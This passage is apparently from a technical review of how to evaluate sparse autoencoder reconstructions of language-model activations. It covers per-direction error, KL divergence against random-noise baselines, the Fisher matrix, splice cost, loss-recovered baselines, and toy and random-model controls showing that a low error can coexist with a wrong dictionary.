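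Better reconstruction doesn't always make probes more accurate. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia-160M SAE to reduce its reconstruction error, and probes on the full dictionary were 93.69% accurate before and 93.71% after. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, PC1 bypass reduced Qwen's content error by a third, but changed the average accuracy of probes on 20 latents by less than one percentage point in every model tested. The extra variance explained may lie along directions that the probing tasks don't use, or the tasks may be too easy to show a difference.

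One can also probe the encoder's scores before TopK sets most of them to zero. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) did this to check whether the zeroing destroys useful information. When the probes used each latent's maximum over the text, accuracy was equivalent with and without the zeroing. But high accuracy on these scores is weak evidence about the reconstruction, because an encoder with more latents than dimensions can preserve the whole activation in its scores even if the sparse code then discards most of it.

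### Rows of the unembedding matrix

A language model's last step multiplies the normalized final activation by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the score that determines how probable the model considers that token. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token $v$ is

$$\ell_v = \frac{(g\odot w_v)\cdot x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

where $w_v$ is the token's row and $g$ the normalization gain. An evaluator can multiply each row by $g$ and use the result as a direction $u$. The difference between two rows is often more useful, because it determines which of the two tokens the model prefers. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so an evaluator who uses single rows should first subtract the average row.

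Averaging the error over all rows is convenient but hard to interpret. GPT-2 has 50,257 rows in 768 dimensions, so many rows must overlap, and the average counts their shared parts repeatedly. Singular value decomposition makes the weights explicit. It finds perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the activation space and a number $\sigma_i$ for how strongly the matrix reads each one. With the gain already included in $W_U$, the sum of squared errors over all rows is

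$$\|W_U e\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot e)^2$$

Cancedda (2024) found in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that one singular value in Meta's LLaMA2-13B is far larger than the others, and that its direction is closely related to token frequency. One direction can therefore dominate an average over rows, as it can the pooled FVU. Reporting the FVU along each $v_i$ avoids this.

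The formula for $\ell_v$ applies to the final activation. At a middle layer, later layers transform the activation, so the rows describe only its direct contribution to the logits. A better approximation uses the average Jacobian $J$, a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final activation. The direction for token $v$ becomes $J^{\top}(g\odot w_v)$.

### Directions the output layer barely reads

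A reconstruction can have zero error along unembedding directions and still make the model's probabilities badly wrong. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that GPT-2's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of its 768 input directions to almost zero. A few neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to these directions. Their output makes the final activation longer, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token. When Stolfo and colleagues removed the variation in these neurons' output, the loss changed much less if they held LayerNorm's divisor fixed than if they let it change. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2-7B.

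Suppose a final activation of length 50 has a component of length 30 that the unembedding reads and a perpendicular component of length 40 that it does not read. If an SAE reproduces the first component exactly and drops the second, the error along every unembedding row is zero. But the reconstruction has length 30 instead of 50, so normalization makes every logit 5/3 as large. A logit gap of 3 between two tokens becomes 5, and the odds between them rise from about 20 to 1 to about 148 to 1. Computing the logits from the normalized reconstruction would reveal this change, so an evaluator should always also measure the error after normalization.

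Directions that the output layer barely reads can have another function at earlier layers. Cancedda studied the 5% of directions that LLaMA2's unembedding reads most weakly, which he called "dark". In the 13B model, the feed-forward layer at layer 3 writes a very large vector to the start token, almost entirely in these directions. The vector makes that token an attention sink and remains until the last few layers. Removing the dark directions from the residual stream after layer 3 raised the model's loss substantially.

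Most of the damage came from the start token. When Cancedda swapped the dark components between texts at the same position, which leaves the start token unchanged, the sharp rise in loss disappeared. The rise returned when he removed the components from the start token alone. When he kept the dark directions and removed 25% of the others after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. An evaluator should therefore report error in the weakly read directions separately for start tokens and ordinary text.

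The average Jacobian accounts for more of the model's computation, but it can also underestimate a direction's importance. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) used it to divide Gemma-2-2B's activation space into 1,536 "live" directions with the greatest average effect on the final activation and 768 "quiet" ones. Keeping only the live part of the activations recovered 95% of the model's loss at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, on a scale where zeroing the activation scores 0%. An SAE with 40 active latents, trained on the full activations, recovered 98% and 97%. Dropping the quiet third of the directions therefore increased the loss more than twice as much as using the SAE did.

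By contrast, on SAEBench's classification tasks, probes limited to a few coordinates did better on the live part of the activation than on the full activation. Noroozi and colleagues caution that an average over contexts can miss directions that matter only in particular contexts or at intermediate layers.

Small components can also matter. Researchers at Anthropic developed the Jacobian method and used it to find directions tied to particular words in Claude. They report that patterns along these directions causally affect Claude's performance on some tasks, even though they are smaller than its other representations.

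### Low-variance principal components

Principal components need no labels, and because they are perpendicular, they can cover the whole space without counting any part twice. The evaluator fits them on one set of activations, sorts them by variance, and computes the FVU of each on another set. Groups of 50 or 100 neighbouring components give more stable results than single ones. The FVU of a group is its total error divided by its total variance.

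The smallest components are difficult to estimate. Delisle and Tan fitted PC1 on 50,000 activations, which is ample for a direction that dominates the variance. But suppose 3,584 directions all had a true variance of 1. Random matrix theory predicts that the smallest component fitted to 50,000 independent activations would appear to have a variance of about

$$\left(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{3584}{50000}}\right)^2 \approx 0.54$$

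On new activations, its variance would be close to 1. Dividing the error on new data by the variance on the fitting data would nearly double the FVU, so both should be measured on the new data. Tokens from the same document are similar, which makes the problem worse.

Rounding also adds variance unrelated to the model's representations. Delisle and Tan ran most of their models in 16-bit floating point and the Gemma models in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format. Bfloat16 rounds a massive activation of 2,622 to the nearest multiple of 16, which can add a variance of about 21 to that dimension. An evaluator can measure the rounding error by recomputing a few thousand activations at higher precision, then leave out components whose variance is no larger than that of the error.

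### Choosing the directions

An evaluator who can choose any direction has a lot of control over the result. If $E$ is the average of $e e^{\top}$ over tokens and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_u = \frac{u^{\top}E\,u}{u^{\top}C\,u}$$

When $C$ is invertible, the highest and lowest possible values are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $C^{-1}E$. In the earlier example with variances of 96, 3 and 1, they are 100% and 0% for the same SAE, so two people could each report a correct number and reach opposite conclusions.

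Choosing directions at random doesn't solve this problem, because averaging over all directions gives a numerator of $\mathrm{MSE}/d$ and a denominator of $V/d$, and their ratio is the total FVU again. The weights in the total FVU are also a choice, but everyone uses the same ones and can't adjust them after seeing the results.

Evaluators can get much of that protection by choosing the directions before they score any SAE and publishing every result, including those that show no problem. To help interpret the results, they can also measure error along control directions, such as the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels, or random directions with about the same share of the variance as the concept's direction. If the FVU is 40% along the concept's direction and 35% to 45% along the controls, the loss is not specific to that concept, although it may still matter to someone who needs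 the concept.

Few published evaluations report errors along individual directions. Delisle and Tan come closest by separating PC1 from everything else, but this isolates only one direction. As a result, no normal range has been established for FVU along a probe or unembedding direction, so comparing an SAE with controls or with other SAEs at the same layer is more informative than using a fixed pass mark.

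## Comparing the error's effect with that of random noise

Running the model with the error in place measures how much the error changes its predictions, without anyone having to choose directions in advance. Judging whether a KL divergence of 0.1 is large or small still requires a baseline, and random noise of the same length is a natural one. If the SAE's error changes the model's predictions more than equally long random errors do, the squared error understates the damage.

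### The equal-distance test

An evaluator splices in the reconstruction and measures the KL divergence at the model's output, then does the same with a random point at the same distance from $x$,

$$x_{\text{rand}} = x + \|e\|\,u,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector drawn evenly from all directions. Both replacements have the same squared error, so the ratio of the two KL divergences should be about 1 if squared error measures the effect on the model.

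Wes Gurnee ran this test in 2024 on residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. Using the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as using the random point, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, since replacing one layer's output is a smaller change than replacing the whole stream.

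Gurnee then tested several mundane explanations. Shrinkage did not cause the gap in the residual stream, because the gap remained after he corrected the norm. A few extreme tokens did not cause it either, because the whole distribution of KL values had shifted upwards. When he replaced the activation at only one position, the KL divergence there was still more than twice that of the random replacement. The gap therefore cannot be fully explained by SAE errors at neighbouring tokens resembling one another and adding up through attention while random errors cancel.

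The ratio varied widely between tokens. Gurnee compared individual layer 6 reconstructions with 500 random points each. Some had about the same effect as the random points, but many had a far larger effect. The gap was not systematically larger for rare tokens than for common ones, but tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers.

### The Fisher matrix

For small errors, calculus shows what squared error leaves out. The KL divergence is zero when $e = 0$ and can never be negative, so it has no first-order term there. The leading term is quadratic:

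$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}F\,e$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ records how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in each direction. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write it as

$$F = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J,$$

where $p$ holds the next-token probabilities and $J$ is the Jacobian, which gives the change in each logit per unit change in the activation. Researchers differ on which distribution comes first in the KL divergence. For small errors the order makes no difference, since both give the same quadratic term, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains.

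If $F$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, $cI$, the formula would reduce to $\tfrac{c}{2}\|e\|^2$, and squared error would predict the KL divergence exactly. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) uses this simplification to decide how coarsely to round a model's weights. Training an SAE on MSE makes the same assumption about activations, and also assumes that $c$ is the same for every token.

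Suppose instead that activations have 1,000 dimensions and the model responds to only one of them, with a sensitivity of 4. An error of length 1 along that dimension produces a KL divergence of about ½ × 4 = 2. A random error of length 1 has the same squared error, but on average only a thousandth of its squared length lies along that dimension, so it produces an average KL divergence of about 0.002.

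The same formula gives the expected result of Gurnee's test. A random error meets the average sensitivity over all $d$ directions, which is $\mathrm{tr}(F)/d$, so

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{SAE})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{random})} \approx \frac{e^{\top}F\,e\,/\,\|e\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(F)/d}$$

A ratio of 3 means that the SAE's error lies along directions three times as sensitive as average. In the example, this requires only that 0.3% of the error's squared length lie along the sensitive direction instead of 0.1%. So the ratios Gurnee found don't require the error to be concentrated in sensitive directions.

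Measurements show that real models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. *FishBack* (2026) computed $F$ for GPT-2 small in 100 contexts per layer and used it to calculate the effective number of sensitive directions. This number would be 768 if the model were equally sensitive to all directions, but it was about 130 at layer 11 and about 18 at layer 3. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that the sensitivities fall off as a power law across six orders of magnitude.

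Nobody needs to build the whole matrix to use it. If $\delta = Je$ lists the changes in the logits, multiplying out the formula for $F$ gives

$$e^{\top}F\,e = \sum_v p_v\,\delta_v^2 - \Big(\sum_v p_v\,\delta_v\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by each token's probability. An evaluator can compute $\delta$ for each token with a single directional derivative, then check the approximation against the measured KL divergence.

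The check matters because SAE errors may be too large for the approximation to hold. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and an error changes the gap between their logits by 0.2. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.005, which is almost exact. If the gap changes by 4, the formula gives 2, but the true value is 1.3.

### Choosing a fair kind of noise

Gurnee acknowledged a weakness in using his random points as a baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, while his noise spreads evenly over all of them. Most of the noise may fall along directions the model hardly uses, so almost any realistic change would look harmful by comparison.

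If noise has covariance $C$ and mean squared length $r^2$, its expected KL divergence under the quadratic approximation is

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(FC)}{\mathrm{tr}(C)}$$

In the 1,000-dimensional example, if the sensitive direction has 0.3% of the activations' variance, noise with the same covariance as the activations has three times the effect of evenly spread noise. An SAE that leaves the same fraction of variance unexplained in every direction produces errors with this covariance, so it would have a ratio of 3 against Gurnee's baseline even though it reconstructs the sensitive direction as well as any other.

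Noise based on real activations requires care. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, pushed GPT-2's activations towards activations from other texts and towards random vectors with matched covariance. The model's predictions changed sooner when the push was towards a real activation. However, the direction from $x$ to another activation $x'$ is $x' - x$, so moving along it partly removes the original activation as well as adding something new.

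Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed that component by using the difference between two activations from other tokens. They made one version with real activations and one with random vectors of matched covariance. At layer 6, both versions had much more effect than evenly spread noise but less than directions that subtracted the original activation. The two versions differed little, so most of the advantage of real activations in the earlier experiment probably came from the subtraction. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying he had become less confident in that result.

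Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test. They confirmed that reconstructions change predictions far more than evenly spread noise does, but found that the new baselines generally came much closer to the SAE's effect. At layer 6, SAEs at several sparsity levels had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched baseline. At other layers the match was less consistent. Lee's longer write-up, *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, reports that the SAE was sometimes above the baseline and sometimes below it.

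The new baseline undercuts the claim that SAE errors are pathological, because an ordinary SAE's error seems to do about as much damage as a typical difference between activations of the same length. Engels and colleagues summarise these two follow-ups as showing that the effect disappears. That is too strong, since the gap varied by layer and Heimersheim and Mendel's report did not test SAE errors.

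Squared error is still a poor measure of effect in the follow-ups. Evenly spread noise and SAE error of equal squared length differ severalfold in their effects on GPT-2. The choice of baseline changes only whether the SAE is to blame for the difference. In other experiments, too, natural changes have larger effects than random ones. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped part of a model's state between texts, within a band of directions that the output layer reads weakly. The real changes lay more along sensitive directions than random changes inside the same band did, by factors of 4.2 in Qwen3-8B and 3.1 in Qwen3-1.7B once near-zero directions were left out.

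Lee and Heimersheim's baseline is not perfectly matched to SAE errors either, because reconstruction also removes part of the original activation. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as it is when the reconstruction has the best length, then the cosine between the change $\hat{x} - x$ and $-x$ is

$$\frac{e\cdot x}{\|e\|\,\|x\|} = \frac{\|e\|}{\|x\|}$$

With a relative error of 30%, 9% of the change's squared length comes from subtracting part of the activation itself. For a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an average of 0.13% of the squared length lies along the activation.

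For a cleaner comparison, the covariance should come from ordinary tokens only. With GPT-2's outliers included, about 97% of the variance can lie along the first principal component, and nearly all the noise would point that way. An evaluator can also replace a token's error with the SAE's error from a different token, rescaled to the same length. This keeps the directions in which the SAE usually errs but removes the link to the current token. If a token's own error does more damage than errors from other tokens, the SAE is losing something specific to that token.

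### Whether a large effect could be a good sign

Some researchers saw Gurnee's result as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. In their account, later layers read an activation along many directions and filter out small readings, which limits interference between features. A random error would spread thinly over all these directions, so most of the readings would stay small enough to be filtered out. If an SAE has found the right directions but gives some latents slightly wrong values, its error would fall on only a few directions and change those readings enough to alter the computation.

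Heimersheim and Mendel's experiments offer some support for the idea of a threshold. They rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 in random directions while keeping the norm fixed. The predictions stayed on a plateau, barely changing until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no plateau when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation. A plateau also limits the Fisher account, because sensitivity measured at the activation doesn't show where the plateau ends.

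The optimistic reading, that the SAE finds the right directions but gives them wrong values, does not easily explain the variation between tokens. If it were correct, nearly every reconstruction should do more damage than random noise, but Gurnee found many that did not. An SAE that misses features entirely would also produce errors along directions that affect the model's output, so the size of the effect cannot distinguish a good dictionary from an incomplete one.

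A more direct test would change the values of the active latents slightly, keep the same latents active, and compare the effect with that of noise of equal length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) ran a related test with artificial activations built from SAE latents. Matching the statistics and geometry of real latents made the artificial activations behave more like real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus. A plain sum of latents therefore lacks some property of real activations that affects how GPT-2 responds.

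### Training on the model's output

If squared error and the effect on predictions are different quantities, an SAE trained to preserve predictions should score poorly on squared error. Braun and colleagues tested this with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's output, as described earlier. At equal L0, these SAEs raised GPT-2's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Doubling the ordinary SAE's training data or enlarging its dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap.

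The reconstructions themselves were much worse. The table adds a third SAE and average norm ratios to the earlier comparison of layer-6 SAEs whose reconstructions degrade the model's performance by similar amounts when spliced in.

| Training target | L0 | Splice cost | Norm ratio, first position | Norm ratio, later positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 0.145 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
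| Output KL and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

A reconstruction with 31% of the right length must have an error at least 69% as long as the activation. The average relative squared error of the output-trained SAE at later positions is therefore at least 48%, even if every reconstruction points in exactly the right direction. Part of this error is harmless, since LayerNorm divides out length and the training target does little to penalize the wrong length. Normalizing the activations before comparing them raised the variance explained considerably, but the output-trained SAEs still scored lower than the ordinary one.

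PC1 at layer 10, the functionally unimportant direction mentioned earlier, shows why the two targets diverge. It is almost exactly the direction of the first-position outliers. When Braun and colleagues replaced its value at every later position with a value from another text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, the smallest for any of the first 30 principal components. The ordinary SAE still had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from PC1, because reconstructing that detail reduced squared error even though it barely affected GPT-2's output. The SAE trained on the output and later layers had only 2 latents in that region, and the correlation between the original and reconstructed PC1 values was 0.26.

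An SAE can easily do better than the noise baseline in the equal-distance test while reconstructing activations badly, as end-to-end SAEs show. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled each SAE's error to different lengths, errors from ordinary SAEs affected the output about as much as covariance-matched noise. Errors from both types of end-to-end SAE had much less effect than the noise up to a length of about 50, after which their effect rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average, so these SAEs can move an activation more than halfway to an unrelated one with little effect on the output.

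Lee and Heimersheim added single decoder directions to GPT-2's activations, using SAEs with an L0 of about 30. Contrary to what one might expect, directions from the SAE trained only on the output changed the model's predictions least. Lee suspects that such SAEs lower the KL divergence by using parts of the activation space that real activations rarely occupy. Ordinary SAEs with different random seeds learned similar features, but two output-trained SAEs learned quite different ones, so many dictionaries can apparently produce the same predictions.

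Later work reduced the compute needed to train SAEs on the model's output. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and switched to an equal mix of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the extra loss from splicing in the reconstruction by 20–50%, usually matching full end-to-end training. The mix is a better choice than KL divergence alone, because dropping squared error gave virtually the same loss on held-out text but a significantly worse MSE.

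A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, which can alter each weight matrix along only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily correctable fault. This is consistent with the model being sensitive to only a few directions, since a small correction along them could lower the KL divergence a lot while barely changing the MSE. But the fine-tuned SAEs improved on some of SAEBench's other tests and got worse on others.

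Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, took the opposite approach and fine-tuned the language model around a fixed SAE. If only the layers after the SAE change, the activations, reconstructions and FVE stay the same, so any fall in splice cost comes from those layers adapting to the error. Splice cost therefore depends on the rest of the model as well as on the dictionary.

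### The limits of splice cost

Many researchers now judge reconstructions mainly by their effect on the model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the raw rise in loss as its main measure of fidelity and FVE as a secondary one, because FVE ignores how errors affect later computation. The rise in loss is the simplest output measure, but it can give an SAE a better score for changing the model's behaviour.

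Splicing changes the loss on one prediction by $\log\big(p(v^*)/q(v^*)\big)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the original and spliced probabilities and $v^*$ is the token that actually comes next. The KL divergence averages the same log ratio over the whole vocabulary, weighted by $p$. If the text followed the model's probabilities exactly, the two would be equal on average. Real text doesn't, so the change in loss can be negative even on average. Suppose a model gives the correct token and one alternative a probability of 0.5 each, and splicing changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The loss falls by 0.47, while the KL divergence is 0.22.

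*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports this pattern in a trained SAE. With 64 active latents, the SAE lowered the model's loss below its original value, but its KL divergence was 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for a TopK SAE, and its normalized MSE was 0.24, compared with 0.13. *ScopeSAE* attributes all three results to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help prediction, and argues that the high KL divergence reflects sharper predictions rather than a corrupted reconstruction. But sharper predictions still differ from the original model's, which matters if the goal is to explain that model.

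In the same comparison, another SAE, RouteSAE, had a worse normalized MSE than TopK (0.17) but a lower KL divergence (83). Squared error, KL divergence and loss thus gave three different rankings.

There is still a case for keeping the loss. When splicing lowers the probability of the correct token, the SAE has probably lost something useful that the model had learned, while shifts among unlikely tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain. But a model can also be confidently wrong for interesting reasons, and only the KL divergence measures a change in which wrong tokens it favors. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, since they come from the same two runs.

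Neither measure shows whether the latents predict behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect in six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B. The predictions were no more accurate for prompts that the SAEs reconstructed well. Across three behaviours, the correlation between a prompt's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the prediction error was between −0.11 and 0.03.

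### What "loss recovered" is relative to

Loss recovered compares the splice cost with the damage from a much cruder replacement:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The usual baseline sets the activation to zero, which makes almost any residual-stream SAE look good. Other papers use different baselines under similar names. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces activations with their mean, so a score of zero means that the reconstruction is worth no more than a constant vector. A 2026 research log by obiohagwu, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, divides the rise in loss by the original loss and subtracts the result from one. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE, 7 with the mean activation and 13 with zeros. The same SAE then gets these scores:

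| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered, zero baseline | 91% |
| Loss recovered, mean baseline | 80% |
| One minus the relative rise in loss | 50% |
| Splice cost | 1.0 |

If splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss by 1.0 nat, the model gives the correct token, in geometric average, only 37% of its original probability. A score of 91% does not show this drop. The mean is a better baseline, for the same reason that FVE measures distance from the mean, but outlier tokens can pull the mean away from ordinary activations. A paper that reports any of these percentages should also give the original, spliced and baseline losses, so that readers can convert between them.

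In the research log, an SAE with eight active latents explained 96.1% of the variance at a middle layer of Pythia-410M, but splicing it in raised the loss by 76.5%. The corresponding SAE for Pythia-70M explained only 80.7% of the variance but raised the loss less, by 66%. One direction accounts for up to 92% of the variance at that layer of the larger model, so a total FVU of 3.9% could mean a content FVU as high as 50%.

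Those SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens, and the uncertainty ranges for the two losses overlap. Training on 50 million tokens halved the rise in loss for Pythia-70M, to 33%, but raised FVE by less than six percentage points. In a separate check with 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, the larger model had the smaller relative rise in loss. The comparison is therefore good evidence that FVE can miss large differences at the output, but not that larger models are harder to reconstruct.

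The increase in loss from splicing in a reconstruction is not fully comparable between models. Reducing a loss from 2.0 to 1.5 usually takes far more training compute than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5, so an increase of 0.5 is equivalent to losing more training compute in the stronger model. Gao and colleagues accounted for this with GPT-4 by converting the spliced loss into the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. This conversion requires a reliable scaling curve for the same family of models, which most evaluators don't have. KL divergence has a similar problem, because a strong model might lose much of its internal structure and still predict common words correctly.

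## Checking what a good score says about the features

An SAE can have a small error on every token and in every direction, leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, and still have learned the wrong dictionary. The error depends only on the sum of the active latents' contributions, and different dictionaries can produce the same sums.

Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so the activation is (1, 1) for a dog and (1, 0) for any other animal. A dictionary with the two true directions reconstructs both activations exactly. So does a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose latents stand for "animal other than a dog" and "dog". The wrong dictionary is also sparser, because it needs one active latent for a dog instead of two.

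Real SAEs show signs of the same ambiguity. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't check which of these dictionaries is closer to them. They can make that check on artificial activations built from features they chose.

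### When the true dictionary has the higher error

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied SAEs limited to fewer active latents than there are features present. Its worked example can be described using the animals above. Suppose 40% of activations are (1, 0), for animals other than dogs, 40% are (1, 1), for dogs, and the rest are zero. If the SAE can use only one latent at a time, the true dictionary leaves out "dog" every time it occurs, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the "animal" latent tilts towards "dog", to point along (0.6, 0.4), the squared error becomes 0.308 for other animals and 0.077 for dogs, and the average falls to 0.154. Turning the "dog" latent to point along (1, 1) instead would reduce the error to zero.

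A small tilt helps in more general cases too. Suppose feature $i$ has a latent that tilts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$, and the features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$. When both are present but only latent $i$ is active, the squared error is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$$

When feature $j$ is absent, the tilt adds an error of only about $\varepsilon^2 m_i^2$. The benefit grows with $\varepsilon$ and the harm with $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the MSE when the features are perpendicular, the TopK SAE has no biases, and some activations contain more features than the SAE has active latents.

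They confirmed this by training an SAE on data with five features, starting from the true dictionary. On average, two features were present and the SAE was allowed 1.8 active latents. Training moved the SAE away from the true dictionary. Each latent gained a positive component of features that tended to occur with its own and a negative component of features that tended not to. Uncorrelated features did not mix, although the proof predicts that they should. This is likely because the proof leaves out the decoder bias, which can already supply the average amount of a missing feature.

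In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were present on average. An SAE with five active latents (an L0 of five) reached an MSE of 2.73, while the true dictionary with the same limit had an MSE of 4.88. With 11 active latents, training recovered the true features. Someone comparing the two dictionaries by MSE at an L0 of five would have rejected the correct one. The usual plot of error against L0 does not prevent this mistake, because the trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 below 11.

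The right L0 for a language model is unknown, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a way to detect values that are too low. When L0 is too low, latents absorb the same features and overlap, so the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions should rise. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes on a few latents worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The evidence is only suggestive, because the average was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values in Gemma.

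### Explaining 71% of the variance with 9% of the features

A correct L0 does not guarantee the right features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 present in each activation. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can explain about the same share of the variance yet learn very different dictionaries. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8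 with any latent.

In the uneven version, the recovered features were mostly the common ones, because common features contribute more to the average error. The features' probabilities ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and every feature had the same distribution of strengths. The most common 9% of features therefore account for about 59% of the variance, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE could miss 1,600 features and still explain more than 99% of the variance.

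A score of 71% is low for these data, however, because they contain no noise. The true directions with the true values would explain all the variance, so the missing 29% already shows that the decomposition is incomplete. The toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* is stronger evidence against trusting a low error, because there the wrong dictionary has a lower error than the right one.

### Partly random dictionaries

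Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, where they compared ordinary training with three baselines that restrict what an SAE can learn:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. Only the encoder and biases can adapt.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random encoder vectors. The SAE learns the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

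The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy uses the best single latent for each concept. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
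| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

An SAE with random directions can thus explain more than half of the variance. The encoder has tens of thousands of directions to choose from, and some combination of 160 will come fairly close to most activations. Explaining 50% or 60% of the variance at this width and L0 is therefore almost no evidence of learned features. The frozen decoder explained this much partly because its directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. With directions spread evenly over the space, it explained only 43%.

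The baselines reconstruct less accurately than fully trained SAEs, although Korznikov and colleagues describe them as matching. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, 45% more than the trained SAE's 14.8%. In all 30 comparisons, which covered two models, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance. Its probing accuracy was significantly higher in 21 of them and its editing score in 20. Of these three measures, reconstruction best distinguished learned dictionaries from partly random ones.

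The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can align a direction with a feature far more closely than chance would. This baseline's good results therefore don't show that random directions are enough.

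### SAEs on untrained transformers

A different control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model at initialization and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings, variance explained and cosine similarity were similar for the trained and random models. An AI judge's scores for how well the latents could be explained were often similar too.

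Both scores were often far lower in another control, which gave the model a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding. Reconstruction therefore depends on structure in the activations, but much of that structure can come from the text. A random network still gives the same token the same embedding each time, and some tokens are much more common than others. If an input is a sparse sum $\sum_i z_i f_i$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $\sum_i z_i\,(W f_i)$, which has the same coefficients and so is just as sparse. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser.

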